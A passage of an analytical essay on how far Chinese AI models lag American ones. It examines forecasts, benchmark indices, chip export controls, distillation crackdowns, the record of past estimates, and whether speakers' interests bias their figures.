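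McGuire's boldest forecast is that fully cutting China off from American chips, models and chipmaking tools would produce a lead "measured in years, not months". If compute at the leading labs keeps growing fourfold a year, a two-year lag in compute would mean American labs had 16 times as much as Chinese ones. Parrack estimated that the leading American labs had 3.5 times as much. Chinese models have also lagged by less than the difference in compute would suggest. So a lead of years is possible only if the controls cut China's compute far below its present level, or if distillation and access to American models have contributed a great deal to Chinese progress.

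Another fellow, Michael Horowitz, accepts that American models are ahead but, like Ding, thinks adoption matters more. He adds that the United States can't assume its lead will last on its own.

Gradient Flow makes the narrower claim that the American lead in coding agents is large and doesn't appear to be closing. It argues that professional users show American labs where their models fail, which helps the labs improve the models and attract more such users. Open-weight developers get less of this information because they can't see what happens on their customers' machines.

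The American advantage in coding depends on the test. GLM-5.2 came first in a global ranking for agentic coding in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com, but it did badly on CAISI's private PortBench. Gradient Flow gives too little evidence for the claim that the advantage isn't shrinking.

### Where the nine-month figure comes from

In late November 2026, several news outlets reported that Chinese AI was in trouble. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described threats from new American chip rules and from American labs' efforts to stop distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

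DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The estimate appears to be an internal forecast, and the article names no source for it.

So nobody has measured a nine-month gap, and the forecast applies only if distillation stops completely, which hasn't happened. In *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Constantin (2026) describes how Moonshot found other models to distill after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access.

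The forecast also starts from a lower figure than independent testers have found. DeepSeek's researchers expected the loss of distillation to add three to six months to the US lead. Added to the average gap of about six months in the first eight months of 2026, that would make nine to 12 months, a large increase but still within the four to 14 months that Epoch AI has found since 2023.

The evidence of delays at particular companies is better. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but did not. One of them said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The new rule on foreign data centres could delay the model into 2027. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, while GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that week,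 is built on an older model a quarter of that size.

The News International puts the new rule's threshold at roughly 750 H100s. Meituan's training cluster had the computing power of at least 17,000 H100s, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than a large training run needs.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its foreign compute. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before, a 12-month interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. China's average lag would grow by less if other Chinese labs released strong models in between.

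Tencent also said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. If these reports are right, the chip shortage is affecting large companies as well as start-ups.

### Has the gap widened since July?

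To show that the lag is growing, an evaluator would need to use the same tests throughout and compare dates at similar points in the release cycle. Kimi K3, for example, was 4.4 months behind on the ECI in July. If no better Chinese model had come out before Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the gap would have reached 7.6 months by 22 October just because time had passed.

Huxiu describes a dramatic widening of the gap on the Artificial Analysis index, from four points in January 2026 to 18 in December. The scores in between show that the index's tests changed over that period, as well as the models.

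| Date | American model | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | – | 4 |
| July | Claude Fable 5 (60) | Kimi K3 (57) | 3 |
| Late October, old tests | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (55) | 3 |
| Late October, version 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | 12 |
| 8 December, version 5.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | MiniMax-M4 (47) | 18 |

The new tests alone added nine points to the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. They may have revealed a real weakness in Kimi, since Huxiu says version 5.0 puts more weight on private questions and complex agent tasks. But Kimi could have had that weakness all year without the old tests detecting it, so the nine points aren't evidence that China fell further behind.

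The next six points of growth in the gap are better evidence, because both comparisons use version 5.0. In about six weeks, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. On 8 December, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places, and MiniMax-M4 was twelfth.

Six weeks is still a short period, and its timing favored the United States. It began days after Moonshot released its best model and included a major release from Anthropic, while Z.ai's flagship was late. Converting the increase into months would also require knowing when an American model first reached 47 on the new tests.

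Other data, which run only to early autumn, show no widening. On the ECI, China's average lag from January to August was about six months, slightly less than the average since 2023. On LiveBench the gap fell to about 3% in October, which China Daily calls the lowest on record. The sharp widening came later and appears on one index. The next flagships from Z.ai and Moonshot will be a better test, because if they are further behind on release day than Kimi K3 was, it will be hard to attribute the wider gap to release timing.

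### Replies to the case for a growing lead

Chinese labs learn methods from American papers and products, and from people who change jobs. Yao, for example, moved from OpenAI to Tencent. McGuire had doubts about V4, but he thought its new form of attention showed that Chinese labs were largely keeping pace with American ones in algorithmic efficiency.

Copying American discoveries would limit the lag even if AI sped up American research, as long as copying still took only a few months. But if American labs make discoveries faster, Chinese researchers will have more to copy each month. They will also see less of it if those labs keep their best models and methods to themselves.

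Chinese labs avoid many failed experiments by following the leaders, but this saves them less when the training run itself is the main expense. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, and a lab that already knows a model of that size is worth building still needs the chips to train it.

**American labs may slow down.** If safety concerns lead them to delay releasing their strongest models, the gap between released models will shrink, but the labs could still use those models for research. Their actual lead would shrink only if they also slowed their research, and the size of the change would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress.

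**Chinese compute is growing.** *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes experts who expect US chip controls to hurt Chinese labs in the short term but give Beijing another reason to develop its own chips faster. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings.

More chips will let Chinese labs build better models, but will narrow the gap only if China's compute grows faster than America's or Chinese labs use their compute more efficiently. Alibaba's spending plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while four American companies together spent at least $350 billion in 2025. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's compute deficit as "large and growing".

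**China has more labs to draw on.** In the autumn, MiniMax overtook Moonshot on the Artificial Analysis index within about six weeks, which gives some support to Gul's point about China's many labs. But it moved ahead by one point, while the American lead over both labs grew. The new rules on chips and the safeguards against distillation also affect many Chinese labs at once.

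## How well have earlier estimates of the gap held up?

Most of the best-known estimates made before 2025 were wrong. Those made until about 2021 tended to predict that China would take the lead, while those made after ChatGPT's release put China too far behind. The later estimates can be checked against Epoch AI's index, which gives a lag for every date since 2023 and never puts it above 14 months.

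The estimates in the table come from people and organizations that had reason to know the field. Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, wrote *AI Superpowers* (2018). Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Joe Tsai is chairman of Alibaba. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, wrote a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao. Recorded Future is a security company.

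| Date | Speaker | Claim | Measure used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Chinese government | Level with the leaders by 2020, world-leading by 2030 | None | Missed 2020; 2030 still open |
| November 2017 | Schmidt | US leads for five years, then China catches up fast | None | Roughly right |
| 2018 | Lee | China could pass the US in business AI in as few as two years | Data and users | Too vague to score |
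| 2019 | Ding | China's strength is exaggerated | – | Right about the best models |
| 2020 | Schmidt | China will lead unless the US spends billions more | None | Too vague to score |
| 2021 | Lee | AI will help China lead the world in technology within 20 years | None | Too early to score |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years behind | Chinese researchers' opinions | Too long; 14 months at most |
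| April 2024 | Tsai | "Probably two years behind" | Own opinion | Too long; 14 months at most |
| 2024 | Schmidt | Two or three years behind | Own opinion | Too long; 14 months at most |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | The US trails China | New Chinese models | Wrong; the US still led |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Three to six months behind | Arena ratings | Right at the time, too short by November |

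### The forecasts that China would lead

Lee thought the age of discovery in AI was giving way to an age of implementation. He expected that engineers would need to be competent rather than brilliant, and that the country with the most data would win. Fortune (2018) reported in its review that Lee considered China's advantage in data overwhelming, partly because its 800 million internet users did so much on their phones. The two-year forecast comes from a talk described in NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*. Lee said only that China "could" get ahead, and there is no agreed measure of sophistication in business AI.

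Lee's forecast failed if it is read as a prediction that China would build the best models. Looking back on the book after ChatGPT, Roach (2023) argued that China's expected advantage in data counted for less with a technology that benefits from the free flow of ideas. But Lee was writing mostly about applications, and American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* calls his view of AI as something like electricity perhaps the most influential view of AI in China.

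Fortune (2024) later made the opposite argument about data, calling it the "critical problem" for Chinese models because the Chinese-language internet holds less information than the open web. That argument didn't hold up well either. Recorded Future (2025) found that Chinese companies train on English text and use some of the same public collections of web pages as American companies.

Other forecasts of Chinese leadership relied on research papers and investment. According to China Leadership Monitor, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, suggested that China was poised to overtake the United States in making new advances. The commission cited shares of the most-cited papers and investment in start-ups. It gave no date, but American companies have built every frontier model since 2023.

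Ding was an early dissenter from the "conventional wisdom" that China was close to becoming the world leader (Vanian, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Schmidt's 2017 forecast has also held up well. He expected China to catch up "extremely quickly" after about five years (*Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’*, 2017). The American lead lasted through 2022, and most of the narrowing since then took place between September 2023 and January 2025.

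Schmidt's later warning, reported by Vanian (2020), can't be tested, because he could have blamed a Chinese lead on too little US spending and credited the spending if China didn't take the lead. Caixin Global (2021) published Lee's 20-year forecast, which runs until 2041.

### Why "two or three years" was too long

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that China trailed by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. They also noted that Baidu had launched its Ernie Bot with only recorded demonstrations, and that Chinese labs depended on foreign research and chips. Of the Chinese models whose chips they could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones.

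GPT-4 was then the best American model. Epoch AI estimates that a Chinese model matched it in May 2024. If China had been at least two years behind, that would not have happened before March 2025.

A measured figure was already available, and it was shorter. In Ding's interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, also from June 2023, he said Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on benchmarks. The time fell again for later models:

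- **GPT-3:** 18 to 24 months, by Ding's count.
- **GPT-4:** 14 months.
- **o1:** five months for a Chinese model to come within a point on the ECI, and seven to pass it.
- **GPT-5:** about eight months, by CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The lag therefore shrank mostly before 2025. A forecast based on the GPT-3 figure would have overestimated the later lag, and extending the falling trend after o1 would have underestimated it.

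The essay's argument about regulation has held up only in part. Toner and her co-authors thought China's censorship and strict AI rules would hold its developers back, and that the United States could therefore regulate without losing its lead. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China largely caught up during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations. This counts against the claim that the rules would be a serious obstacle, but it supports the conclusion that a country can regulate AI and still make fast progress.

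Tsai explained the lag differently, blaming it partly on American chip controls, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2024). Fortune's writer agreed with his two-year estimate after attending an AI conference in Shanghai that July. Yet two months earlier, according to Recorded Future, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI had matched the Arena rating that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had reached less than three months before. Arena tends to make gaps look small, but that result should have raised doubts about a two-year lag.

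### Did the gap move as much as opinion?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) says Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value the following week, and that headlines compared the release to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Gul puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Eric Schmidt called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point", according to TechCrunch's *Eric Schmidt says DeepSeek marks a ‘turning point’* (2025).

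Schmidt had changed his mind before R1. Earlier in 2024, in an interview excerpted by CEOInterviews, he said the United States was ahead by "two or three years probably" and called that lead "an eternity". The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (2024) reported that by November he was saying the United States trailed China. In CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he says "I'm now wrong" about a lag of two years or more, and credits new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

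The gap had narrowed by the time R1 was released, but opinion moved further, from two or three years to a few months, because it had started too high. R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI, between two OpenAI models that Epoch AI lists at 136.6 (o1-mini, from September 2024) and 142.7 (o1, from December). R1 was therefore 4.3 months behind counting from o1-mini, or 1.1 months counting from o1. Epoch AI's published minimum of four months is close to the longer figure. The lag had been 14 months the previous May, so it fell by at least nine months in less than a year.

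The contrast is much clearer with Kimi K3. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks for the first time". On the ECI, Kimi was 4.4 months behind when Moonshot announced it. Qwen3.7-Max, the best Chinese model in May, had been 5.3 months behind on its release day, so the gap had narrowed by less than a month. The Artificial Analysis index gave some support to "weeks", since it put Kimi about six weeks behind.

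These releases were more surprising than the measurements justified, partly because few people update their estimate of the gap between big releases. A year of gradual progress can then come as a single shock. News coverage also peaks just after a strong Chinese model comes out, which is when the lag is shortest.

Another reason was R1's surprisingly low price of $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares may have been worried that AI would need fewer chips, which is a separate question from how many months China was behind.

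Observers disagree about whether R1 should have surprised anyone. The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, by a former Baidu employee, argues that China's investment in education, research and computing had made such progress "all but inevitable". An article in *American Affairs* argues that R1's technical advances were overstated but that the reaction showed how complacent Americans had become. Progress is easy to call inevitable in hindsight, but Recorded Future's ratings data support the point about complacency, since they show that Chinese models had been gaining on American ones for months.

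Recorded Future's own estimate, published after the shock, was much more accurate. It put the lag at three to six months on 8 May 2025, when the lag on the ECI was 4.7 months. Recorded Future also thought the lag was shortening and might stay between three and six months in the short term, but by the end of November the lag had grown to about seven and a half months.

### Do estimates follow the speaker's interest?

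Many people who estimate the gap stand to gain from the answer:

- **Chip sellers** can argue for fewer export controls if China seems close anyway. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". He then said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind".
- **American labs** can use a small gap to argue for tighter controls or lighter regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".
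- **American officials** can present a lead as their own success. President Trump said "We're leading China" when he explained why he had cancelled an order on AI.
- **Chinese state media** want to report national progress. China Daily described the 3% gap of October 2026 as "the lowest on record".
- **Chinese labs** want customers to think their models are good, but they also want chips and capital. Lin Junyang of Alibaba called a 20% chance of China leading "already very optimistic".
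- **Consultants** may have clients who would benefit from a particular policy. Triolo, for example, put DeepSeek and Z.ai among "the top four global frontier AI labs".

In these quotations, the speakers' estimates often match their interests, but that is weak evidence of bias because the same interest can usually be made to fit either answer. Altman warned that China might gain on the United States and Trump said the United States was ahead, yet both were giving a reason to be careful about regulation. Within a year, Schmidt went from saying the United States had a long lead to saying China was ahead, but he wanted the United States to put more effort into AI both times.

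People can also form a belief about the gap first and support a policy because of it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials came to think that human-level AI was near and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. People who believe this have a reason to support export controls even if they have nothing to gain personally.

A wrong estimate does not prove bias. Before R1, Tsai, Schmidt and the Chinese researchers whom Toner and her co-authors consulted all put the lag at about two years or more. Tsai wanted chips for a Chinese company, Schmidt was an American advocate of more spending on AI, and Toner and her co-authors were arguing for regulation. Their aims differed, so a shared misperception explains the mistake better than self-interest does.

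Experts may assess the same model differently because they use different standards. In DW's report on Kimi K3, Graylin judged the model by price and said the remaining difference didn't matter to "98% of customers", while Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, asked whether good test scores reflect real learning.

Better evidence of bias would be a speaker who repeatedly errs in the direction that suits them, while neutral observers using the same measure on the same date do not. Huang's "nanoseconds" remark comes closest, because the lag on the ECI was more than six months at the time and the error favoured Nvidia. But it is a single remark and an obvious figure of speech.

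China Daily's 3% figure for the gap was accurate for one leaderboard. Three weeks later, the gap was 12 points, or about 21%, on another index. If the newspaper regularly reported record lows and ignored figures like that one, it would be misleading its readers by choosing the most convenient measure, even if each figure it printed was accurate.

Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who supports export controls, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, a gap near Epoch AI's average. Zhang, a former ByteDance engineer quoted by index.vn, says every big Chinese technology company has a good model "on paper" but that he doesn't think they are good enough. His interest is less clear because he no longer works at ByteDance.

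### A fairer test than picked quotations

Anyone can make a group look foolish or biased by quoting it selectively. In a fair test, a fixed panel with members from each interested group would estimate the same measure at regular intervals, and every answer would be published.

The closest thing to a test of earlier estimates is a small set of guesses that scaling01 published in July 2026, before Epoch AI gave Kimi K3 an official ECI score of 157.3.

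| Source of the estimate | Estimated score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01's readers | 158 to 159 | 0.7 to 1.7 too high |
| The commentator Teortaxes | 157 to 158 | Correct |
| scaling01's own guess | 156 to 157 | At least 0.3 too low |
| Conversion from the Artificial Analysis index | 158.3 | 1.0 too high |
| Calculation from early benchmark results | 155.5 | 1.8 too low |

All five guesses were within two points, and the largest error equals about a month and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The guesses put Kimi roughly three to five months behind, while newspapers that week were writing about a lead of weeks. The guessers knew the index well and had already seen some of Kimi's results, so this was much easier than forecasting the gap years ahead. The guesses also covered only one model, but they suggest that people can estimate the gap quite accurately when they agree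 on what they are measuring.
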